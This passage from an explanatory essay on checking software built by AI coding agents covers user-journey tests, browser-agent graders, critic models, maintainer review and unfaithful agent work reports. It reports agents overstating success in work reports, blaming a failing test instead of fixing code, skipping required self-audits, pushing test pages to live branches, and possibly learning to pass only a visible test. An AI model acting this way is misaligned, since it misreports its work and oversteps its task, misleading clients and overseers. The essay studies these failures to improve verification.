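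| Target test | 6.31% | 9.01% |
| All three | 4.95% | 8.11% |

With the correct requirements, agents submitted 219 projects. Of these, 184 passed the build and regression checks but failed the target test, so they still worked but didn't do what the client had asked for.

Agents could have achieved the high build and regression rates without changing any code, because Wang and colleagues kept only requests where the original project already passed both checks and failed the target test. Among the attempts that built, 14 of 130 (about 11%) passed the target test when the agents worked from the conversation, and 20 of 214 (about 9%) passed when they had the correct requirements. The correct requirements therefore led to more working builds, but not to a larger share that did what the client wanted. The sample is small, with 37 requests from seven projects, and the agents had only 30 minutes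 per request.

So the objection is right that a successful launch is weak evidence that the rest of the contract has been met. Defenders of the product view can accept this because their chain continues past launch and ends with the user journey.

The first four steps still settle some questions. A package that won't install on the machine the contract names is incomplete, even if it passes every other test. Successful installation meets R6, which Ines listed as a separate requirement, and lets her run every later test on the program she will use. The tests on `b71e` all passed on the agent's computer, but they could not have shown that the tracker wouldn't open on hers.

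## The product must work when delivered: the final user journey

Ines repeats the outdated checks on revision `e3d8`, and they all pass. Nine of the ten items in her contract now count as met. Only R7, which requires a new user to succeed unaided, is still open.

People who hold the product view treat R7, the final user journey, as decisive, even though R1, R4 and R6 already cover recording, exporting and installing, and each has passing evidence. A user needs the features to work one after another on the same data, and testing each feature separately doesn't show that they do.

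### Faults between parts that each work

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) compared scripted tests with checks by a browser agent, a model that operates software by clicking and typing on screen. Eight models each attempted twelve tasks three times, producing 288 builds. Each task was to build a copy of a well-known business product from an empty folder and a written specification. The scripted tests mainly examined the server behind each product, and the browser agent then worked through user journeys.

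GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot, a program for managing customers and sales, passed about 85% of the scripted tests but only about 14% of the browser agent's checks. The code for contacts and deals worked, but users couldn't reach it through the interface. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes produced the opposite fault, where a task seemed to succeed on screen but the stored record was wrong or hadn't changed.

The pass rates also varied widely by category:

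| Category | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Authentication, such as signing up and logging in | 79% |
| Validation of what the user enters | 63% |
| Creating, reading, updating and deleting records | 53% |
| Concurrency: two requests at the same moment | 50% |
| Time logic, such as time zones and business hours | 43% |
| User experience | 32% |

The browser agent's overall score is separate from the 32% and averages about 47% across the eight models. Mercor, which ran the test, sells evaluation services, so it benefits from results suggesting that existing tests miss a lot. But it accepted a task only after an expert's reference solution had scored 100% on both kinds of test three times, so the tests are at least possible to pass.

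Connections to outside services are another weak point. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tested web applications built by models by running user journeys through them. Applications built by the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 71% of the journeys when they used no outside service, but 30% when they had to send email and take payments. Only seven applications needed both, and they may have been harder in other ways.

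Some journeys fail for reasons other than a fault between parts. Tran and colleagues classified the failures in applications that had started successfully, and 46.7% came from a missing feature, which a check of each requirement should also catch. Another 20.4% involved logging in or getting the right role. In 14.8%, the application blocked something it should have allowed, most often because the database's access rules were wrong. These last two groups, about a third of the failures, look more like faults between parts.

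### Writing a journey

A written journey needs a starting state, the user's actions, the results the user should see, and what should still be there after a restart. One of Tran and colleagues' examples tests a small social network called Zeeter. In shortened form:

1. Sign up as member A, publish a post and sign out.
2. Sign up as member B, open A's profile and follow A.
3. Check that A's post appears in B's feed.
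4. Sign out, sign in as A and check for a notification that names B.

The journey covers posting, following, the feed and notifications using the same post and the same two members, whereas a list would have a separate item for each feature. The full version gives exact usernames and wording, so the tester knows what to look for. Each journey uses its own accounts, so data left by one can't affect another.

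None of the ten published Zeeter journeys restarts the application. Signing out and back in shows that the server still has the data, but the server might be holding it only in memory. The final user journey therefore has to include an explicit restart.

Ines writes the following journey for her business partner, Jonas:

- *Starting state.* A newly reset Windows 11 laptop with Ines's spreadsheet program, the installer for `e3d8` and no time entries. Jonas has never seen the tracker.
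- *Actions.* Install the tracker. Record an hour for a client called Moreau, then an hour for one called Lindqvist. Shut down the laptop and start it again. Export the month and open the file in the spreadsheet program.
- *Visible result.* After each save, the list shows the new entry and the client's monthly total includes it.
- *After the restart.* The list, the totals and the exported file still contain both hours.

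The restart comes from R5 and matches how people would use the tracker, since they will close it many times before the end of the month. Jonas's instructions list what to achieve but not which buttons to press, because any help counts as failure under R7.

### A person, a script or an agent

A person can notice problems that nobody wrote down, such as a misleading label. Only a person who is new to the tracker can supply the evidence for R7, so each person can do so only once. People are also slow, and they don't always agree. Tran and colleagues' three reviewers followed the same steps on the same applications, and each pair agreed on 88.6% to 93.6% of the verdicts.

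A fixed browser script, like the one that tested the browser piano, uses few enough resources to run on every revision. But its programmer must specify in advance how to find each control, and the script can apply only the rules the programmer wrote.

Those rules can be wrong even for something as simple as following a link. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a script that judged whether a click had opened a new page by checking whether the page's address had changed. For 24 controls, the script's verdicts matched those of people who looked at screenshots from before and after the click in 50% of cases. Some applications show new content without changing the address, and others change the address but show a fallback page. When the script checked the content instead, agreement rose to 88%.

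A browser agent follows steps written in ordinary language and finds the controls itself, so the same journey works on applications with different layouts. It takes longer than a script and may click the wrong thing or misread the screen. It may also get through an interface that would confuse Jonas, so its success wouldn't count towards R7.

### How well a browser agent grades

Vibe Code Bench uses a browser agent for all its grading. It has 100 specifications for web applications, from a habit tracker to a tool for approving purchases. GPT-5 drafted each specification with 6 to 23 journeys, and two product managers edited them. The specifications contain 964 journeys with 10,131 steps in total. A coding agent gets one specification and up to five hours to build an application that starts with a fixed command.

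Grading then has four stages:

1. The grading program starts the application. If it can't reach the application, every journey fails.
2. For each journey, a browser agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 opens a fresh browser, carries out the steps and marks each one as passed or failed.
3. The journey passes if at least 90% of its steps pass.
4. The application's score is the share of its journeys that pass. The model's score is the average over 50 test applications.

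The third stage is less strict than it sounds, because a journey with 10 to 19 steps can pass even if one step fails. Only journeys with fewer than ten steps must pass every step. The full Zeeter journey has 11 steps, and the last checks for the notification. An application that never sent the notification could still pass the journey with 10 of the 11 steps, or 91%.

To check the browser agent's reliability, people carried out the same steps by hand on 18 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts matched theirs on 86.4% of steps on average, slightly less often than the people matched each other. GPT-5.2's verdicts in the same role matched on only 36.1%, less often than a coin toss would. Anyone planning to rely on a browser agent therefore has to compare that particular model's verdicts with people's first.

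Agreement over a whole journey is lower than agreement on single steps. If disagreements were independent, all ten verdicts in a ten-step journey would match a person's in

0.864¹⁰ ≈ 0.23,

or about 23% of journeys. Two people who agree on 91% of steps would manage only 39%. The true figures are probably higher, because a failed login, for example, makes later steps fail whoever is testing.

In Vibe Code Bench, people approve the journeys before grading begins. In *You Don't Know Until You Click*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2025) have the agent decide what to test as well as run the tests. Their system, AppEvalPilot, reads the requirements and writes about 15 to 20 test cases. It then operates the application with a simulated mouse and keyboard and marks each case as pass, fail or uncertain.

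Bian and colleagues compared AppEvalPilot with professional testers on 49 applications. The testers ran AppEvalPilot's own test cases by hand, and by that standard its verdicts were right 92% of the time. That figure doesn't account for problems the test cases didn't cover. The paper's conclusion gives a different accuracy, "up to 87%".

The testers also judged each application directly against its list of features. AppEvalPilot's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs, where 1 would be perfect. This is better evidence, because here the testers didn't depend on AppEvalPilot's choice of tests. Models that rated only the code or the appearance gave scores that were, on average, about three times as far from the testers' scores as AppEvalPilot's were.

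### How many journeys succeed

Tran and colleagues tested 16 models in March 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.6%, and the weakest model scored 1.2%. Only 8.8% of the applications built by the top five models passed every journey.

Results on bug-fixing tests predicted these scores poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 were 2.8 percentage points apart on SWE-bench but 42.7 points apart on Vibe Code Bench. *ViBench* (2026), another benchmark of whole applications, found a similar pattern in open-weight models. Some that were competitive on SWE-bench had rates of complete failure of up to 40%.

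Newer models do much better. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first on 3 December, with 83.5%. The company had changed the grading in November. A journey now passes only if every step passes, which fixes the problem in the Zeeter example. A second model also reviews each failed check against the screenshots and other records. When Vals AI regraded existing applications, all the scores fell. The progress since March is therefore probably larger than the 22 points between the March and December leaders' scores.

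Even so, about one journey in six fails for the best model. A client who receives one application can't tell from the average which ones will fail.

### Agents that don't check their own pages

A coding agent can test its own application before handing it over. In Tran and colleagues' study, models that used a browser more during development tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 16 tested. Testing may have improved the applications, or stronger models may do more testing.

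Telling an agent to check its work doesn't ensure that it will. Guo and colleagues gave agents complete designs for web and Android applications, with pictures of every page. The instructions for web applications required the agent to audit each page by rereading the description, going through the design's list of elements, reopening the picture and searching its code for every named element. In 73.0% of the recorded runs, across both kinds of application, the agents never did a page-by-page audit. In 44.5%, they never opened the pictures.

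Even done properly, that audit would have missed many faults. Searching the code can confirm that a button exists, but not that clicking it does anything. Guo and colleagues tried the controls in the finished web applications and found at least one unresponsive control in 90.1% of the applications they audited.

### The last entry in the time tracker

Jonas installs the tracker and works out how to record his two hours without help. Both entries appear in the list, and the totals are right. He shuts down the laptop, starts it again and opens the tracker. When he exports the month, the spreadsheet has only one row, for Moreau, and is missing the hour for Lindqvist, which he recorded last.

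The tracker saves in the wrong order. When a user records an entry, the tracker writes its data file before adding the entry to the list it keeps in memory, so the file is always one entry behind. This doesn't show while the program is running, because the list, the totals and the export all use the copy in memory.

The test for R5 should have caught the fault that lost the user an hour of work. It ran on the right revision and on a clean machine, but it only closed and reopened the tracker's window before comparing the entries. The program had kept running in the background with the data still in memory, so the test passed. In Gao's terms, the evidence came from the wrong operation, because the test reopened a window instead of restarting the program.

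| Item | Before the journey | After the journey | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R5: entries survive a restart | Met | Unmet | The last entry disappears after a real restart |
| R7: a new user succeeds unaided | Unknown | Unmet | Jonas's export lacks an hour he recorded |
| C1: works without a network | Met | Unknown | Its evidence relied on the same restart test |

Ines sends the delivery back. The agent has to reverse the order of the two operations and repair the restart test so that it ends the program completely. Someone should run the repaired test on `e3d8` first, where it should fail.

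R7 also needs a new tester because Jonas has now seen the tracker. The contract's evidence entry for R7 names Ines's business partner, so Ines has to change that entry before anyone else's recording can count.

### Objections to relying on journeys

Critics say that user-journey tests are slow, give unstable results and cover few of the paths through a program. They also say that a browser agent makes mistakes when it grades these tests.

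Time and cost matter less than they used to. AppEvalPilot took about nine minutes and $0.26 per application, and Vals AI says its grading currently costs about $2 per application. A person's time costs more, but Ines needs Jonas only when the tracker is otherwise ready.

To test the stability of the browser agent's grades, Tran and colleagues had it grade the same 18 applications five times. The standard errors of the average scores were between 1 and 3 percentage points. Most of the variation in the study came from the coding agents, which built a different application each time. But individual verdicts can change between runs even when the averages are stable, and a client with one application depends on those verdicts.

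The objection that journeys cover too little is harder to answer. Vibe Code Bench averages fewer than ten journeys per application. In Chauhan and colleagues' study, 22 of 24 copies of the online-shop platform Shopify sold the last item twice when two customers checked out at once. A journey in which one person buys one item would never reveal this fault. Journeys therefore can't replace tests of simultaneous use, calculations or unusual input.

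Vals AI's second judge reviews only failed checks, so it can reduce false rejections, but nobody reviews a step that the browser agent wrongly passed. One remedy is to check the stored result as well as the screen. For the tracker, a script can compare the exported file with the entries the tester typed. This would also catch faults like GPT-5.6 Sol's, where only the screen showed success.

Defenders of journeys recommend writing one short journey at the start, running it on every revision and adding others according to risk. For Ines, a script could record an entry, end the program, start it again, export the month and compare the file with the expected result. This test would have failed on the first revision with the saving fault, when the agent had just written the code and the cause was easy to find.

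Risk depends on how likely a fault is and how much harm it would do. Losing the hours from the old program would hurt Ines most, and the test for C2 only opens her old files. The second journey could therefore open one of those files, add an entry, restart and confirm that everything is still there. Another journey could export an entry that runs past midnight. A slightly crooked column heading would do little harm, so it can wait until a person looks at the screen.

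The correlation between browser use and scores is consistent with this routine, and so is Vangala and Malik's finding that agents repair most installation faults once they see the error, but neither study tested the routine itself. An agent that sees the same journey on every revision may also learn to pass only that journey, as some agents did with the data-table tests at Microsoft. Ines should therefore keep at least one journey hidden from the agent until the end.

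## The view that an independent reviewer must decide

User journeys, like tests and contracts, check only what somebody thought to write down. People who hold the fourth view conclude that a reviewer who didn't produce the software must examine it and decide whether to accept it.

They argue partly that even careful requirements need interpretation. Under R7 in Ines's contract, any help counts as failure. If the next tester opens the tracker's own help page, someone has to decide whether that is help. Some qualities are also hard to write as requirements. A contract can require documentation, but it is hard to test whether it is clear, or whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code.

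Supporters of independent review also argue that whoever did the work shouldn't be the one to approve it, because a mistaken assumption can end up in both the software and its author's checks. In an example from *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a task asked for a search pattern that finds dates in log lines that also contain an internet address. When one of its own tests failed, the model MiniMax-M2.5 attributed the failure to a mistake in the test. It finished with 39 passes and no failures, but the pattern still missed any date that came before the address.

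### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers decide which changes enter an open-source project, so their verdicts are a useful comparison with test results. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. For each patch, they said whether they would merge it or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favours the agents.

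Reviewers don't always agree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that human programmers had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore adjusted each model's result:

adjusted merge rate = share of attempts that maintainers would merge ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its attempts merged gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

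Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, or 34.9 points below without the adjustment. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests this isn't always true, but METR got similar results when it corrected for the few patches it had found that the tests wrongly failed.

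The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the reported problem. Of these, only poor code quality is clearly something a list of requirements can't capture. Better tests could have caught many of the other problems.

METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 describes a smaller study of 18 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of runs, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed.

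In the March study, the agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The figure of one half also may not hold for current agents, because those in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

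The 68% acceptance rate also raises a difficulty for the fourth view. Maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had accepted, although on average they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. Whether a nearly finished patch is accepted seems to depend partly on who reviews it and when.

### How a critic works

The reviewer doesn't have to be a person. A critic is a separate model that examines the delivery and returns its findings. Zhang and colleagues set theirs up as follows:

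1. The critic starts in a fresh context, without the agent's conversation. It receives the task and the agent's changes, and it can run the delivered software but has no permission to change it.
2. It lists every requirement in the task and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. It also has to name the point where a solution that looks right is most likely to be wrong.
3. For each requirement it runs a probe, a small experiment on the software, using the command or screen that a user would use. It works out the expected answer from the task, not from the agent's code.
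4. Before it marks a requirement as met, it has to consider whether a wrong answer could pass the same probe, and whether it has repeated the agent's own mistake.
5. It returns a verdict and the evidence for each requirement. The harness passes any objections to the agent, which repairs the software.

In another run of the log task, the critic tested the pattern on the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and the pattern found nothing. The critic reported that seven of its eight checks had passed and explained why the eighth had failed. The agent's first repair also failed, but the agent kept debugging and eventually passed the hidden tests.

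A critic can also find faults in edge cases. Qwen3.7-Max had rewritten an old COBOL program in Python, and the output files matched in its own comparisons. The critic then tried a payment larger than the account balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version leaves out, which made the record one character too long. Qwen3.7-Max confirmed the difference and fixed it.

A correct finding doesn't always lead to a completed repair. In a third task, the critic showed that cancelled jobs didn't finish cleaning up, but the agent ran out of time before it could complete a fix.

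In the standard version, the critic reviews the software only once. If the critic objects, the harness accepts the agent's next delivery without another review. This falls short of the fourth view, which requires an independent reviewer to accept the version that the user receives.

### Starting from the task or from the agent's claims

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of directing the critic. A *task-first* critic works out what to check from the task alone. A *claim-guided* critic also reads the agent's changes and comments for claims and assumptions, then tries to prove each one false.

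Either approach could have caught the tracker's missing last entry. A task-first critic would start from R5, which requires entries to survive a restart, and might quit the program completely before checking for them. A claim-guided critic would start from the agent's claim that the restart test passed, and might notice that the test only reopened a window. The task-first critic is less likely to adopt the agent's reading of the requirement, while the claim-guided critic has a better idea of where to look.

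Each kind of critic received either the agent's changes alone or the changes and the full log of the agent's work. The table shows how many percentage points each design added to the share of tasks solved, averaged over seven coding models.

| Critic | What it received besides the task | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-first | Changes | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Claim-guided | Changes | +5.9 | +5.1 |
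| Task-first | Changes and full log | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Claim-guided | Changes and full log | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Starting from the task gave better results in three of the four comparisons, but the differences were small. Giving the critic the full log helped on Terminal-Bench but not consistently on SWE-bench Verified, and it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes.

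### Critics compared with other ways of checking

These four critics belong to a larger comparison of 17 designs, which fall into four layers:

- *Instructions* (two designs) tell the agent at the start to run its work and read the output before finishing.
- *Reminders* (three designs) repeat this during the work. Without them, agents ran a recognised check after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited files.
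- *Completion gates* (eight designs) act when the agent tries to stop, or in two designs when it has used 80% of its time. Some ask it to inspect or run its work again. Others tell it that an automated check has found the task incomplete, although no check has taken place.
- *Critics* (four designs) are the ones described above. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model.

Seven models attempted 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts planned for each. Without any of the designs, they solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and about 71% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. In the table, a cost of 1 equals the cost without the design, and the ranges run from the weakest to the strongest design in each layer. The last column counts the combinations of model, design and benchmark in which the model did worse with the design than without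 it.

| Layer | Terminal-Bench, points | SWE-bench Verified, points | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench Verified | Cases that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 | 9 of 28 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 | 11 of 42 |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 for rejections | 1.48–1.56 for rejections | 27 of 112 |
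| Critics | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 | 5 of 56 |

Critics gave the largest average gains and made the fewest cases worse. They also cost less than rejections, because the expensive coding model does less of the extra work. After a rejection that looked like a message from the user, the coding model typically took another 12 to 19 steps with no specific fault to fix. A gentler gate, which asked the agent to recheck its work after 80% of the time had passed, cost 1.13 to 1.20 times the baseline and raised scores by a little over 4 points on each benchmark.

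An agent can damage software while checking its own work, a risk avoided by using a separate critic that can't change the software. Some models scored much lower when they were told to check their own work. DeepSeek V4-Flash fell by 10.7 points on Terminal-Bench with a gate that told it to run and check its changes, and Kimi-K2.7-Code scored lower on the same benchmark with six of the eight gates. In one of Kimi's runs, the agent responded to a gate by testing a website's deployment, which put test pages on the live branches. It left them there and failed the task.

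Most of the individual figures rest on fewer than a hundred runs, so a single run can change a figure by more than a percentage point, and small differences may be chance. The averages also hide large differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points from the critics. The other six models gained an average of only 1.9 to 4.8 points from the critics, but 6.7 from the best gate, an early rejection. So on that benchmark, much of the benefit may come from making the agent work longer, whether or not anyone tells it what is wrong.

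More reviewing improved accuracy slightly. With claim-guided critics on Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7% with one review, 66.1% with up to four rounds of review, and 65.8% with four separate critics. The four critics were cheaper than the four rounds because the agent received all their findings at once.

Zhang and colleagues also tested work that is hard to judge with automatic tests. They wrote 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as a playable game, a spreadsheet and a lamp that customers can configure in 3D. Raters compared two versions from the same model, one made with a checking design and one without. They didn't know which was which. They followed a list of actions on both versions, then chose the better one or called a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

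Instructions and reminders each scored −3.2, and the one gate tested scored +2.7. The four critic designs scored between +13.2 and +23.8, and the best one required the critic to look at the finished product on screen. Much of the critics' advantage comes from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between +71.1 and +92.0. The simple average for the other six models is between about +4 and +13. The raters were company staff, though the study calls them experts, and several of its authors work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. The results still favour critics, but less strongly than the overall scores suggest.

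### When the critic makes the same mistakes

A common objection is that a reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the model it checks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about two models from the same family, because they have similar training. The problem is worse if the reviewer has no specification, because it can then only compare the code with itself.

Suppose the agent's own checks miss 30% of faults and the critic also misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of faults (0.3 × 0.3) get past both. If the critic always misses the same faults as the agent, 30% get past both and the review catches no additional faults.

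Even supporters of automated review accept that a reviewer may wrongly approve software. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, but suggests using several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models, and accepting software only when all of them approve it. This should reduce false acceptance, though each extra reviewer could also wrongly reject good software.

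Some evidence supports using a different model as the reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A fresh session alone made no significant difference. Song is the only author, and an audit of the study's records led to the exclusion of one run whose origin was uncertain.

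Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* that review by a different model can also make code worse. One model wrote a solution to each of 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without being able to run it, and returned a final version. The table shows how many final versions passed the hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
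|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 that had failed and broke 13 that had passed. It did better reviewing its own solutions, which would be unexpected if only shared blind spots mattered. The reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the solution.

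The reviewer broke these solutions by replacing correct work, which is a form of false rejection. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models judging whether code meets its requirements similarly tend to find faults in correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse.

Defenders of critics can reply that a critic should have the requirements and run the software. Two models may make the same mistake about how a program behaves, but a probe shows what it does. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this. On Terminal-Bench, the largest gain from any critic was 19.0 points, for Qwen3.7-Max with a critic from the same family. On SWE-bench Verified, though, the same pairing changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +4.6 points. Running the software also can't help if neither model produces the right probe.

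### When there is too much for people to review

People can bring a different view of the requirements, but they may not be able to review code as fast as agents write it. The human patches in METR's sample changed an average of about 17 lines. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real tasks from a company's established software, where accepted changes had a median of 1,465 lines across 15 files.

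Agents received the full requirements document and the existing code. Liu and colleagues had prepared a list of separate criteria for each task, 750 in total, which company experts had checked before any agent started. They counted a delivery as complete if it scored at least 95 out of 100 and had no criterion entirely missing.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best among the 11 combinations of model and harness, with a mean score of 78.1, but it completed only 6 of the 43 tasks, or 14.0%. Unfinished code and missing connections between parts accounted for 72.0% of the credit the main eight models lost. For instance, an agent might write a function to handle a request but never register it, so the program never calls it.

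Scores also depended on how much interpretation a task needed. The models averaged 75.0 on tasks where less than a quarter of the criteria had to be inferred from the document, and 56.8 where more than half did. The length of the document and the size of the change made little difference.

Liu and colleagues also applied the same criteria to the deliveries that people had already accepted. They found that 14 of the 750 criteria were unmet or only partly met, and the company's experts agreed with those verdicts.

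### Separating a missing feature from missing evidence

To judge this much code, Liu and colleagues used an automated audit that reads the code but doesn't run it. It has three stages:

1. A fixed program looks for clear violations, such as a required structure that isn't there. It can mark a criterion as missing, but it can't mark one as fulfilled.
2. A search collects the code that bears on the criterion, including the connections that let the rest of the program reach it. If the evidence lacks a particular piece of code, the search makes one further attempt to find it.
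3. A model judges each criterion as covered, partial or missing, and has to cite the code that supports its judgement.

The audit also has rules for incomplete evidence. To illustrate, suppose a criterion requires a new page to appear in the application's menu. If the model can inspect all the menu code and the page isn't in it, the verdict is "missing". If that code is in a separate package that the model can't open, the model must name the evidence it needs, and the criterion stays unresolved. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a verdict of "partial". An unresolved criterion blocks the final score, so nobody can improve a score by leaving out items that are hard to check.

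The audit distinguishes "unmet" from "unknown", the terms used for Ines's contract. Zhang and colleagues' critic distinguishes them less clearly. It can mark an item "unverified", but it must treat an inconclusive probe as a reason to send the work back, and the agent then receives a message that the task is not complete.

Three technical staff rechecked all 750 verdicts on one model's deliveries and agreed with 95.2% of them. They could see the audit's verdicts and evidence as they worked, which may have raised the agreement. Like any review that only reads code, the audit might well have passed the tracker installer with the missing library.

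### Whether contracts and evidence shorten review

People who favour contracts reply that reviewers don't need to read everything. If each requirement has its own verdict and evidence, a reviewer can go straight to the items that are unmet, unknown or open to interpretation. In Ines's first matrix, that would have been four of the ten items. Much as a browser agent can work through user journeys, a critic can run the routine probes and leave the disputed cases to a person.

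Liu and colleagues' results suggest that written criteria make verdicts more reliable, which this approach requires. When they replaced the detailed criteria in their audit with short descriptions, its agreement with the staff fell from 95.2% to 70.3%. But the criteria had to come with a way of using them. Giving them to a model that simply judged each item didn't help: agreement was 76.0% with the criteria and 77.6% without them.

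There is much less evidence about time. The average time to deliver a requirement at the company in the study fell from 30.36 days in February to 14.03 in August, while the company was using the audit's findings to improve its coding agent. But there was no comparison group for that period, and the figure covers the whole process, not just review. The study also did not measure how long a person takes to review a delivery with and without a contract.

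The saving is also likely to be smaller for the qualities that METR's maintainers cared about. A contract can require code to pass an automatic style check, and a reviewer can read the result in seconds. It is harder to write an evidence item that shows whether the code is too complicated for the problem it solves, so a maintainer would still have to read the code to judge that.

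## Can the agent's own report count as evidence?

The quickest place for a reviewer to look for open items is the agent's work report, but people disagree about how much a reviewer can rely on it.

One view is that an agent's report is a claim that proves nothing by itself. An agent can write "all tests pass" whether or not the software works, and the developer in task 211 received a detailed report that was wrong. VeriCUA's verdict rules reflect this view, since they never count a requirement as met on an assertion alone.

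Others would count the report as evidence because the agent has seen the whole run. It has a record of which commands failed, what it tried and dropped, and which checks it skipped, and much of this leaves no trace in the delivered files. Reconstructing it takes a lot of work. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed logs from 45 working sessions with a coding agent, averaging about 2,270 records per session. Few clients would read that much, and repeating every check would use up part of the time the agent was supposed to save.

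### How reports go wrong, and how often

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* has two separate samples, one for each half of this question.

For the first sample, the researchers took the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting and kept those in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. The logs were clear enough to classify 339 of these claims, from 258 cases.

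| Kind of error | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent raised a limit on search results and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still asked for 100 results. |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent added four to-dos to a list of six and reported 14. |
| Faulty explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent program without isolating it. |
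| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check belonged to the previous version. |

(The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims fit two categories.)

Overstated success often starts from a real result. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been hanging when OpenCode, a coding tool, started up. The agent loaded the plugin in isolation, with a stand-in for OpenCode, which took 19 milliseconds, and reported that the plugin should start normally. The user tried it at once, and it still hung. The agent had described its test correctly, but the test didn't show whether the plugin would start in the real OpenCode.

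This sample can't show how often reports are wrong, because every claim in it was an error that a developer noticed and the agent admitted. It may also exaggerate the share of errors that overstate success, since a developer is more likely to notice a broken feature than a wrong count.

To estimate how often reports contain unfaithful claims, the researchers drew a second sample of 500 other sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one. They removed reports that were out of scope or that they couldn't classify, which left 435. One researcher compared each report with the log of the work before it, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

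A claim is "unfaithful" here if the log contradicts it or doesn't fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true. The researchers don't offer 37.24% as an estimate for all coding agents, or for all the sessions in their source. The sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs from public repositories, and company projects may differ.

The rate per claim is lower, at about one in five. The study's published scores imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims with a clear verdict were unfaithful. Most claims were faithful, which gives some support to the second side. But a reader who accepts a whole report has more than a one-in-three chance of accepting something the log doesn't support.

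### Checking a report against its log

The researchers also built an automatic check, FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It works in three steps:

1. It finds each checkable claim in the report.
2. It compares the claim with the log of the session up to that point, looking for the kinds of error in the table above.
3. It marks the claim as faithful or unfaithful and gives the passage, the evidence and a reason.

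For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

The study summarises these results as a macro-F1 score. For each class of claim,

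F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

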